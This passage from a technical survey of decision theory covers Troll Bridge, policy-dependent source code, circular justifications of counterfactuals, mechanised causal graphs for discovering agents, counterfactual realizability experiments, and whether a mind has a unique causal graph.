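2. She crosses only if she has found a proof that crossing pays 10.
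3. Together with the proof of Q, this shows that she doesn't cross.
4. But she does cross, and arithmetic can confirm this by following her code. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if Q is provable, Q is true.

This whole argument can be formalized in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves Q. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10, and she stays.

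Demski objects to her certainty that the bridge would have blown up, because she is reasoning as though crossing it could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to her staying off the bridge, since it is safe only if her logic is consistent and she can't prove that it is.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because she would cross only if she had proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving her own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player who wants to know whether a move is foolish has to work out its consequences without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid the move only because it looks insane, and it might look insane only because the player avoids it.

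The agent makes a real mistake when she uses probabilities. Suppose she gives probability zero to anything that logic can refute, and then follows these rules:

- If the probability that she crosses is zero, cross. (This is the chicken rule again.)
- If the probability that she stays is zero, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of the first rule. Suppose again that Q is provable and that she crosses. She was certain that crossing would give her −10 and staying would give her 0, so she can't have crossed for the expected payoff. She must have used the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This again shows that if Q is provable, it is true, so Q is provable by Löb's theorem. She becomes certain that crossing would give her −10, so she stays.

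The argument works just as well if an explosion loses her only 0.000001. A safe crossing would still gain her 10, so she should cross if she thinks the bridge has more than about a one in ten million chance of holding. She never weighs this risk, because she is certain of the explosion.

Practice may not help her either. Demski describes a learning agent that sometimes tries actions at random, and a troll that treats crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. He reports, without giving the proof, that an agent with learned probabilities for mathematical statements might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops. A simpler learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic.

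These agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious counterfactuals, but the rule also makes them vulnerable to the troll. Taylor accepted that Troll Bridge was a problem for nonrealism, which she thought probably needed the rule.

Demski suggested that a nonrealist use conditional probabilities instead, and treat them as basic. The probability of B given A is usually defined as the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. Under that definition, someone who is certain of "if I cross, the bridge explodes" and gives crossing a positive probability must expect an explosion given that she crosses. If conditional probabilities are basic, she may be able to reject that step. Demski claimed that such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, but he only sketched the idea in this exchange.

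In 2021, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gave another argument for using conditional probabilities. If an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones, someone can offer her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Demski concluded that evidential decision theory gives the correct counterfactuals, though he still considered Troll Bridge a real problem for it.

### Different action, different code

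Taylor preferred her second answer, *policy-dependent source code*. A program can't have two policies, so if the robot had taken Y on reading that its code was A, its code would not have been A. It might have been B, in which case the robot would have read "B" and followed its policy for that observation. In Taylor's view, the robot was wrong to imagine acting differently while still reading the same code.

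We normally assume that what an agent sees can depend on its earlier actions but not its later ones. Taylor drops this assumption and lets the code the robot reads depend on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading the code. She therefore thinks this answer fits naturally with updateless decision theory, in which an agent compares whole policies.

An agent who reasons this way pays in the counterfactual mugging. If she supposes that she refuses on tails, she also supposes that she had different code and that Omega, predicting from that code, would have paid her nothing on heads. In the transparent problem, if she supposes that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, she also supposes that Omega left the box empty. A commenter remarked that the robot's source code plays much the same role as Omega in Newcomb's problem. Taylor agreed that learning "my code is A" is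 much like learning "Omega predicts that I will do whatever A does".

The approach also handles the five-and-ten problem. The first step of a spurious proof is to show that code A returns a certain action, and the second is to infer that anything follows if the agent does something else. The agent rejects the second step because she would have had different code if she had acted differently. Taylor thought this made the chicken rule unnecessary.

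But the supposition requires changes far back in the past. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepted this and expected the chain to end in different random events, different initial conditions, different laws of physics or a different answer to the question of which agent one is. Dorr also let the past vary, but where possible only in microscopic respects, which are much smaller changes than a different program.

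It is also unclear which program B should be, since many programs take Y in the robot's situation. Taylor said that the choice often makes no difference and that one can sometimes consider a whole family of programs, but she agreed that a theoretical problem remained. Another commenter proposed the smallest edit, a program A′ that is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor counted this as one version of her idea, but noted that adding a special case to a program is a "stupid" way to arrive at an action, so a troll could punish it.

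### Going left or right

Demski doubted that supposing the agent had different code was any better than supposing its actual code produced an impossible output. His main example is a robot that repeatedly chooses between a left and a right path. The robot's program has learned that left has always given 10 and that right would give 5, so it goes left.

To evaluate going right, the robot has to imagine a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most probable world containing such a program might be very unlike ours. Perhaps choices between 5 and 10 are rare there, and the right path usually pays 100. If the robot thinks there is a probability w that it lives in such a world, given that it goes right, then going right is worth

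(1 − w) × 5 + w × 100 = 5 + 95w

This is more than 10 once w passes about 5.3%. The robot then goes right and gets 5.

Taylor replied that every account requires imagining something odd here. A program known to maximise some quantity obviously goes left, so it is strange to suppose that the same program goes right. A robot that decides to go right on its hundredth turn could more reasonably expect to learn that its program was never a pure maximiser.

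Demski said this missed his point, which was about the rest of the world, not the program. He asked Taylor to imagine a series of programs with built-in exceptions. Program N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If the worlds that produce such programs vary greatly, and a tenth of them are far better than ours, then one of the first ten or so programs is probably in one of those better worlds.

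If that is the tenth program, the robot can't learn to go left more than 90% of the time. Whenever it is about to exceed that rate, the tenth program's exception applies, so going right looks like evidence that it is the lucky robot, and going left would show that it isn't. It therefore goes right about once every ten turns and averages 9.5 per turn instead of 10. Demski admitted he was guessing how such a robot would reason.

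In reply, Taylor distinguished three things the robot might conclude from supposing that it goes right:

- Going right maximises the quantity it thinks it is maximising.
- It is really maximising something else.
- It isn't a maximiser at all.

Anyone who keeps the program fixed has to choose the first, which she thought the strangest. The other two at least describe possible robots, since an agent can be mistaken about what its own behaviour maximises. She compared the example to cases like Yudkowsky's chewing gum, in which an act is evidence of a hidden condition that it doesn't cause, and she expected her approach to share a lot with evidential decision theory. Demski found the idea more plausible after this but still expected it to fail in his example.

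Taylor's reply explains what the robot should believe about itself, but Demski's objection holds as long as having an odd program is correlated with living in a generous world. The smallest edit would help if everything that doesn't read the program stayed the same. Left would then still pay 10 and right 5, while Omega's prediction would change with the program. But this rule about what to hold fixed doesn't follow from the claim that different behaviour requires different code. Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought.

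### Whether counterfactuals can be explained from outside

Taylor and Demski compared theories partly by asking how well an agent would do if it used them, which is itself a counterfactual question. In January 2022 Chris Leong, who had earlier worked on impossible inputs and erasure, offered $1,000 for the best post on this circularity.

Leong doesn't believe that other possible worlds literally exist, so he thinks counterfactuals are at least partly something people construct. He asked why nobody constructs crazy ones, such as that the world would explode if he published his post. The natural answer is that an agent who reasoned like that would do badly, but to say so, we have to imagine the agent in various possible situations, and somebody has to choose which situations count as possible. An agent who thought the only possibilities were the actual world and one with unicorns and fountains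 of gold would judge methods of reasoning by how they fared in those two worlds, and would probably approve of its own method.

He concluded that we can understand counterfactuals only by using them. He didn't think this made them worthless, since he believed all justification eventually goes in a circle or stops without a reason. He compared his view to Kant's claim that the mind imposes space and time on experience, except that he thought evidence could change the framework, as relativity changed our ideas about space and time.

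Some readers weren't persuaded. One said that nobody would accept "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000". Another described a counterfactual as a model's output for an input nobody has observed, which makes it almost the same as a prediction. Leong answered that a predictive model already needs counterfactuals. A third thought that predictions and counterfactuals both use a mechanism that takes an input and returns an output, whether or not the input describes something real. That seems right about running a given model, but it doesn't tell us which model to run, which was Leong's question.

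The winning entry, tailcalled's *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), treats causation as real and counterfactuals as edited copies of a causal system. We make these copies because they are a convenient way to ask questions about the system.

The argument for causation starts from the fact that the laws of physics work almost equally well in reverse, so the laws alone don't show that earlier states produce later ones. But our universe began in a highly ordered state and has become less ordered. If we picked a final state at random and ran the laws backwards, we would almost never arrive at such an orderly beginning. So tailcalled thinks it far more likely that the universe started ordered and ran forwards. (A commenter pointed out that the ordered beginning then needs an explanation of its own.)

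The next step explains why agents reason causally. A designer is about to install a program in a machine, and f(code) is the future that results from installing a given program. Two candidates behave identically except that the second follows causal decision theory in some situations where the first doesn't. In those situations the second takes the action with the best expected effects, so it does better on average. The designer should install it. The argument needs three assumptions:

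- The program affects the world only through its outputs.
- It has unlimited computing power.
- The designer selects programs by their consequences.

Evolution selects in a similar way, by producing many organisms with slightly different DNA. The ones that reason causally leave more offspring, and tailcalled suggests that this is why humans reason causally. Describing which organisms became common doesn't require claiming that anyone *should* reason causally. But tailcalled finds it more enlightening to say that they became common *because* they reasoned causally, and admits that this explanation may bring back Leong's circle.

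As tailcalled says, none of the three assumptions is realistic. A predictor that reads the code breaks the first. The post's example is a program in a public repository, where anyone can study it and act on what they find. Suppose the machine will face Newcomb's problem and the designer must choose between a one-boxing program and a two-boxing program. Let p be the chance that Omega fills the opaque box if it can't read the program.

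| | One-boxing program | Two-boxing program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omega can't read the code | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Omega reads it with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the first row, changing the program changes only the action, so the program that takes the better action gets more money. In the second row, changing the program also changes the forecast. The two-boxing program still takes the action with the best effects in its situation, but it is much more likely to find an empty box.

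As with the coloured dot, even a small leak favours one-boxing, which does better once the chance that Omega reads the program passes 0.1%. tailcalled didn't consider such leaks fatal and expected the best program to follow some variant of causal decision theory that handles them.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the designer acts before Omega reads the program. Her choice causes the forecast, so causal decision theory tells her to install the one-boxer. Two-boxers already recommend acquiring a one-boxing disposition before the forecast. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent keeps its own properties over time, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

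Martín Soto, a commenter on the winning post, objected that we already need a decision theory to say that one decision theory outperforms another. The objection is strongest when Omega has read the program's code, because causal decision theorists then compare programs with the box's contents held fixed, while evidential decision theorists let the contents vary with the program. If the program affects the world only through its outputs, both can agree on which candidate does better. Counting the winnings of programs that have run doesn't settle which comparison a single agent should make.

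Leong still hadn't found a way to use his idea. In July 2022, he wrote in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* that he hadn't known how to reason within a circular theory of knowledge. Any method for doing so would have to be judged from within some framework, so the reasoning would again be circular.

Even if tailcalled is right that causation is real, someone still has to choose which edit to make. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, a later post, argues that physics doesn't determine that choice. In physics, one can replace some atoms with others and apply the laws from there. But a person who asks how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain changes a variable in her own head from "sunny" to "rainy" and reruns her expectations. If we had rearranged atoms to put a rain cloud over the real picnic, people would have seen it appear from nowhere and panicked, which isn't what she had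 in mind.

The post also discusses what would have happened if a Mr Smith had won the last election. We could change the final count, but then people might discover a counting error. We could change the votes, but then people would be surprised to find that they had voted for him. Changing the voters' minds would require many further decisions about how they came to prefer him. The post proposes editing the variable in the mind, then using the statistical relation between states of mind and states of the world to find which physical situations the edit corresponds to. Nobody had worked out that relation for human concepts, and according to the post it probably depends on details of how our brains developed and what they learned.

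## Recovering an agent's causal graph by experiment, 2022 to 2025

In Newcomb's problem, we draw the causal graph from the story. Omega examined the agent, so we draw an arrow from something about the agent to Omega's forecast. A predictor facing a real agent has no such story, so it has to find the arrows by changing one thing at a time and watching what else changes. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers worked out which graphs an experimenter could recover this way, and which counterfactuals an experiment could test directly.

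### A node for the decision rule

A *mechanised* causal graph adds a *mechanism variable*, written Ṽ, for each ordinary variable V. Ṽ represents how V depends on its causes. An ordinary causal graph has no node for the equation that sets a variable. If V is an agent's decision, Ṽ is her decision rule, and we can edit the rule as well as the decision.

Hiding Ann's umbrella one morning sets the ordinary variable and leaves her rule unchanged, while persuading her to carry an umbrella every day sets the rule.

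One mechanism can also affect another. Suppose Ann's umbrella starts to leak so badly that she gets just as wet with it as without it. This changes the mechanism for *wet*. Once she notices, she stops using the umbrella, so the mechanism for *umbrella* changes too. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for *wet* to the mechanism for *umbrella*, although *umbrella* comes before *wet* in the ordinary graph.

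People who build causal models usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. The way air temperature depends on altitude, for example, stays the same whatever happens to other mechanisms. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use failures of this assumption to detect agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

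A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. Soares and Fallenstein had asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. By this test it doesn't, because the word would stay the same whatever the payoffs were.

A thermostat fails the test as well. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because the training process adapts to the consequences of actions but the finished policy generally doesn't.

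### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the side it chose only 75% of the time. Otherwise, it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the agent chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. An experimenter can change this chance by moving the cheese or making the ice more slippery.

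| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that knows about these changes will go right in the first case and left in the other two, so its rule D̃ depends on both the ice (X̃) and how the cheese is placed (Ũ).

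Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds these arrows from the results of every possible experiment on a given list of ordinary variables and their mechanisms.

1. For each pair of variables, hold everything else fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it ever does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Check that exactly one mechanism points to each ordinary variable, and that no ordinary variable points to a mechanism. If this fails, report an error.
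3. Decide which of the arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*.

An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else. The first condition picks out things an agent values for their own sake, and the second picks out mechanisms that adapt because of what they can achieve.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes both tests. U has no effects to remove, and the mouse stops adapting to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from the ice to the rule fails the first test because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese.

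The second algorithm takes this labelled graph and marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows to the same agent. The output is a *game graph*, a diagram that game theorists draw when they already know who is choosing and why. For the mouse, D is the decision, U is the utility and X is neither.

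Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together return the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Every decision can affect something its agent values, and separate agents don't share a goal.
- Agents always choose the best rule available, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- They break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules for no reason.
- Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
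- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

If a person and a robot share a goal, which breaks the first assumption, the second algorithm treats them as a single agent.

### What Omega would have to control

Omega would learn from these experiments that the mouse chooses a direction to get the cheese. It would also learn what the mouse does under every setting Omega has tried. To predict the mouse's choice under other settings, Omega would have to assume that the mouse keeps choosing whatever is best.

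Omega would learn nothing about the mouse's brain, because none of the variables describes it. To make internal edits, Omega needs variables inside the agent and some way to set them. Watching the agent isn't enough. For example, the robot with a camera, an attendant and an alarm takes both boxes only if it believes the box is full and the alarm is silent.

To someone who only watches, the alarm seems to make no difference, since the robot takes both boxes exactly when it believes the box is full. The arrow from the alarm to the choice shows up only if Omega turns on the alarm while the robot has that belief. This never happens naturally, because the alarm sounds only when the camera and the attendant disagree, and then the robot doesn't believe the box is full. If Omega can set the belief and the alarm separately, the first algorithm finds the arrow.

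Omega would also have to set mechanisms, including the agent's decision rule, and the agent would have to know about changes to the other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times. A change to a mechanism applies to every round, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable applies to one round, after the mouse has finished learning. Measuring a mechanism exactly would take infinitely many rounds. In the usual stories Omega meets the agent once, so it would need to have experimented beforehand on her or on copies of her.

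In the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum summary of the paper, a reader asked how much computation the method needs. Kenton thought it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but to establish that a pair has *no* arrow, the first algorithm has to try every setting of all the other variables. With ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms, each with only two settings, the algorithm could have to try about 100 million combinations. Kenton said that faster methods may exist for systems that meet extra assumptions. His co-author Tom Everitt replied that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant", because the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts.

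### Newcomb's problem with mechanism variables

Everitt also worked with MacDermott and colleagues, who use mechanised graphs to compare decision theories. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, D is the agent's decision, P is Omega's prediction and U is her payoff. Two chains of arrows start at her decision rule:

- D̃ → D → U
- D̃ → P̃ → P → U

In the transparent problem there is one more arrow, P → D, because she sees what Omega put in the box before she chooses.

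An evidential agent conditions on her decision and on whatever she has observed:

E(U | D = d, observations)

In the original problem, her decision is evidence about the prediction through her rule, so she takes one box. In the transparent problem, she already knows P, so only the arrow from D to U matters and she takes both boxes.

A causal agent sets her decision and conditions on her observations:

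E(U | do(D = d), observations)

This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D. As a result, she takes both boxes in both problems.

A functional agent sets her rule and ignores her observations:

E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

Both chains start at D̃, so the prediction changes with the rule and she takes one box in both problems. (MacDermott and colleagues simplify the theory by letting her choose the whole rule, and not just her output for what she observes.)

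To one-box in the transparent problem, an agent has to set her rule and also stop conditioning on the full box. If she kept conditioning on it, she would choose the best rule for a world in which the box is certainly full, and that rule takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if the agent selects a rule without conditioning on her observations, and *updateful* if she selects a decision while conditioning on them. Each of the three kinds of theory can be either, which gives six possibilities. The last column of the table covers a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code.

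| Theory | What the agent does in the graph | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | Conditions on D and observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Sets D, conditions on observations | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Sets D in a logical graph, conditions on observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on D̃ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
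| Updateless causal | Sets D̃ | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Sets D̃ in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless causal decision theory resembles using Salamon's innards graph. Setting the agent's rule changes only her own machine, so she defects against her twin. In a *logical* graph, the rule works like Yudkowsky's algorithm node, so the twin's rule changes with hers and she cooperates.

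The evidential and updateful functional agents behave alike in all three problems, but MacDermott and colleagues expect them to act differently in the termite letter problem, where an evidential agent pays.

Having Omega forecast the agent's actual decision goes wrong in the transparent problem because the prediction and the decision then depend on each other, so the arrows form a loop. If the prediction depends on the agent's rule instead, there is no loop, and any degree of accuracy is consistent with any rule.

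### Whether experiments could supply these graphs

MacDermott and colleagues assume their graphs rather than recover them with a discovery algorithm. They take the arrow from D̃ to P̃ from the description of the problem, but an experiment could check it by reprogramming agents at random before Omega examines them and seeing whether its forecasts change. The forecasts will change if Omega simulates the agents, but not if it only looks at a coloured dot on each agent's forehead, in which case the arrow doesn't belong in the graph. The players in the coloured-dot story couldn't learn this from Omega's perfect record.

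The theories in the table need different kinds of data.

- For evidential decision theory, it's enough to watch similar agents and record their observations, choices and payoffs.
- For causal decision theory, an experimenter has to assign acts at random.
- For updateless causal decision theory, the experimenter assigns decision rules at random.
- For functional decision theory, MacDermott and colleagues know of no suitable experiment, even in principle.

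In the twin problem, for example, the experimenter could alter the compiler that turns the shared source code into a running program, and both machines would change. But Yudkowsky's calculators on Neptune and in Mongolia can compute the same product without sharing any machinery that an experimenter could alter. The discovery algorithm doesn't help either, because it would have to hold the twin's rule fixed while changing the agent's, and in a logical graph the two can't differ.

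MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a substitute, because it needs only observations and seems to disagree with functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined. But it requires conditioning on rules, and an agent can't condition on a rule she is certain she doesn't follow.

Even in the physical graph of Newcomb's problem, the discovery algorithm could miss the difference between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. To test what an agent's decision rule responds to, the experimenter holds Omega's method fixed and tells the agent. Omega's forecast then no longer depends on her, so a one-boxer has as much reason as a two-boxer to take the extra $1,000. The two behave differently only when Omega can respond to the agent's rule, and the correctness proof's assumptions exclude agents who exploit that response.

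Kenton and colleagues give an example of the resulting mistake. Red's choice affects only Blue's payoff, and Blue's choice affects Red's payoff. Blue adapts to Red's rule, so Red can gain by having a rule that leads Blue to respond favorably, much as a one-boxer gains from Omega's response. But Red's act itself doesn't affect Red's payoff, so the second algorithm classifies Red's decision as a chance event. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents who use this kind of influence.

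### Changing what an agent perceives

Suppose Omega has an agent's causal graph and wants to know what she would do if she saw a full box, when the box is empty. It could calculate the answer from a model of her. Raghavan and Bareinboim ask in *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025) when an experimenter can observe such an answer instead.

In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl described a case where this can be done, though many researchers had thought it impossible because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. An experimenter can record which option someone was about to choose and then assign an option at random. The results show how one option works out for people who would have chosen another.

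Raghavan and Bareinboim generalise this into *counterfactual randomisation*, which changes the value that one mechanism receives for a variable without changing the variable's true value. In their example, a program issues speeding tickets from camera footage, and auditors suspect that it is biased against red cars. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers react to the colour. So the auditors take footage of a blue car and recolour the car red. The car's speed was recorded while other drivers saw a blue car, so any change in the program's decisions comes from the colour it receives.

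An input edit does the same thing. Omega can send the robot the signals of a full box and leave the real box empty. (An internal edit, by contrast, is an ordinary intervention on the belief itself.)

*Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, a 2024 technical report by Raghavan and Bareinboim, gives the conditions for editing a perception through a signal. The experimenter must be able to set the signal. The signal must determine the true value of the variable it carries, as the pixels determine the colour of the car. The mechanism that receives the signal must respond only to what it reveals about that variable. The test would fail, for example, if the ticketing program detected and reacted to signs of video editing.

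They also exclude cases in which one mechanism perceives a variable through two separate channels, and suggest merging the channels into one signal. The robot is such a case, and its merged signal has four values, one for each combination of camera and attendant. "Full, full" stands for a full box and "empty, empty" for an empty one. When Omega edited only the camera, it sent "full, empty", which stands for neither, and Omega's forecast was wrong.

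### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that an individual can go through each mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug may have changed in unknown ways, so a second trial on her is like a trial on somebody new.

Their algorithm takes a causal graph, a list of what the experimenter can do, and the combination of facts and counterfactuals the experimenter wants to observe in one individual. It goes through the variables in causal order and lists the inputs each mechanism would need. It fails if a mechanism would need two different values of the same input, or if the experimenter can't supply a required input. Otherwise it carries out the experiment and returns a sample.

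They prove that the algorithm is *complete*, which means that when it fails, no sequence of the listed actions would work for every system with that graph. They also give a simple test for an experimenter who can separately edit what each variable sends to each of its direct effects. Such an experimenter can observe the combination exactly when no variable involved, including those further back in the graph, has to occur in two versions.

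For example, a college might use one program to decide on admissions and another to award scholarships. An experimenter could send both programs the same application, changing only the applicant's name so that each program sees one suggesting a different race, and observe both decisions for one applicant. This would be impossible if a third program read the name and passed a score to the other two, because the third program would have to read two names at once.

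Applied to Omega's questions, the test gives these answers.

| What Omega wants to observe in one agent | Possible? |
| --- | --- |
| The box is empty, and what she does on seeing a full box | Yes, by showing her a fake full box |
| The coin fell heads, and whether she pays on being told tails | Yes, by telling her that it fell tails |
| What she does on seeing a full box, and what she does on seeing an empty one | No |

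In the second row Omega would have to lie, though it is supposed to be honest in the counterfactual mugging. The third row concerns the agent's whole policy in transparent Newcomb. Omega needs to know only what she would do if she saw a full box, but testing this uses up her one decision, and she can't then face the real boxes as though the test had never happened.

This limit doesn't apply to a program that Omega can restore to exactly the same state before each run. Every trial then tests the same agent, so Omega can work out its entire policy one input at a time. For a human agent, Omega would need a copy or a good enough model.

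Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that an agent can run such experiments on herself. In a simulated example, a woman tries to stay within a daily limit on social media. Each evening she chooses between her phone and her computer, and the platform exploits her hidden preferences to keep her online.

| What she does | How often she stays within her limit |
| --- | --- |
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
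| Ignores her inclination and picks a device at random | 70% |
| Notes her inclination, then uses the device that works best given it | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device first, and takes into account which advert she sees | 80% |

An agent who treats her inclination as evidence and her act as an intervention would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she was first inclined to take one box and Omega based its forecast on that inclination, she would gain the extra $1,000 that Spohn excluded by assuming that people act as they have decided. If Omega forecast her final act instead, it would foresee the switch and leave the opaque box empty.

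The completeness result depends on both the graph and the list of abilities being correct. Park and Lee (2026) use the same idea in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* to narrow down which actions a learning agent should try. They insist on stating the abilities explicitly, because a counterfactual can be clearly defined mathematically even when no available experiment can measure it.

### The choice of variables

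Kenton and colleagues' method can recover arrows only between variables that someone has already listed. Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on earlier causal models of agents, objected in a comment on zac_kenton's post that a physical system doesn't come with its variables sorted into ordinary ones and mechanisms, so someone has to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of the agent's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that fights is acting on a wish to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mostly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

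Everitt agreed that the method needs this division, but said that repetition often supplies it. If an agent plays the same game many times, the mechanisms are whatever governs each round, and the ordinary variables are what happens within it. He regarded the reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, since humans who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes. His answer fits the mouse better than it fits an agent who meets Omega only once.

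Even when the division is clear, the labels depend on which other variables are on the list. Kenton and colleagues show this with the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer.

| Variables on the list | What comes out as the decision | What comes out as the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
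| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The number of agents the algorithms find can change too. Some learning systems have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the reward each action would bring. The algorithms find two agents when such a system is described with six variables, but only one when the variables are just the action, its result and the reward.

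Raghavan and Bareinboim's results also depend on the list of variables, because leaving out an intermediate variable can make a distant effect look like a direct one. But leaving it out doesn't give the experimenter any new ability to edit the distant effect's inputs. If a graph implies that an experimenter can make a physically impossible edit, the graph or the list of abilities is wrong.

These differences needn't affect a forecast. Someone who leaves out the blueprint can still predict correctly that a new temperature scale would lead to a different thermometer. The differences matter more in a decision theory, under which the agent should set or condition on whichever node is her decision.

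Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that one knows how to measure and set, and whose values don't exclude one another. The second condition is close to Gallow's rule that every combination of values must be possible. Many lists of variables meet these conditions, but the conditions don't determine whether any list is the correct one for a given mind. A list that meets them can still leave out something Omega needs, such as the attendant who reports to the robot. Omega could then experiment accurately on every variable on its list and still repeat the mistake of editing only the camera signal.

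## Whether a mind has one correct causal graph, results up to 2026

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what makes it true that a physical system runs a particular program, so appealing to the program a mind runs may not settle which variables belong in its causal graph.

### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical system implements any finite automaton, a simple model of a computer that moves between a limited number of states according to a table. For example, a rock's exact physical state changes slightly every second, so over six seconds it passes through six different states, s1 to s6. If we define A as "s1, s3 or s5" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABAB, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B does. If we group the six states differently, the rock implements a different automaton over the same six seconds.

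David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's grouping describes only what the rock happened to do. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* also have followed the table from another state or with another input. Putnam's grouping doesn't specify what would have happened if someone had warmed the rock after three seconds. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

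His reply is a problem for deriving counterfactuals from the program an agent runs. Taylor told Demski that "A('tails') = 'pay'" is a plain fact about a program. Even if that is right, on Chalmers's account a physical agent runs A only if she would respond as A does to inputs she never receives. So we can't use the fact that she runs A as an independent basis for the claim that she would pay on tails, because that claim is part of what "she runs A" means.

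Omega can still learn something from her program. An engineer who knows how each of a machine's transistors would respond to other voltages can work out which program the machine runs, and then what the machine would do with other inputs. But the engineer starts with counterfactuals about the transistors, which the program only summarises.

### Two agents with the same policy

Suppose Omega knows an agent's whole policy and wants to find out what she would do if she believed the box was full. In a simplified transparent Newcomb problem, let x be 1 if she sees a full box, b be 1 if she believes it is full, and a be 1 if she takes both boxes. Otherwise each variable is 0, and a = 0 means she takes only the box that may hold the million. Here are two agents.

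- **Chain:** b = x and a = b. What she sees sets her belief, and her belief sets her action.
- **Fork:** b = x and a = x. What she sees sets her belief and her action separately. Her belief affects only what she says if someone asks about the box.

The variables b, x and a are always equal to each other in both agents, so nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them. Omega examines each agent while the box is empty.

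| What Omega edits | Chain agent | Fork agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | a = 0 | a = 0 |
| Sets x to 1 | a = 1 | a = 1 |
| Sets b to 1 and leaves x at 0 | a = 1 | a = 0 |

If Omega edits the belief, it forecasts that the chain agent would take both boxes, so it leaves the second box empty. The chain agent sees this, takes only the empty box, and gets nothing. Omega forecasts that the fork agent would take one box, so it puts the million in the second box. The fork agent sees the full box, takes both, and gets $1,001,000, even though the two agents have the same policy. If Omega edits x instead, it makes the same forecast for both agents, and both get nothing.

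The effect of an internal edit therefore depends on the graph of the agent's workings, while the effect of an input edit depends only on which action follows each input and where we draw the agent's boundary.

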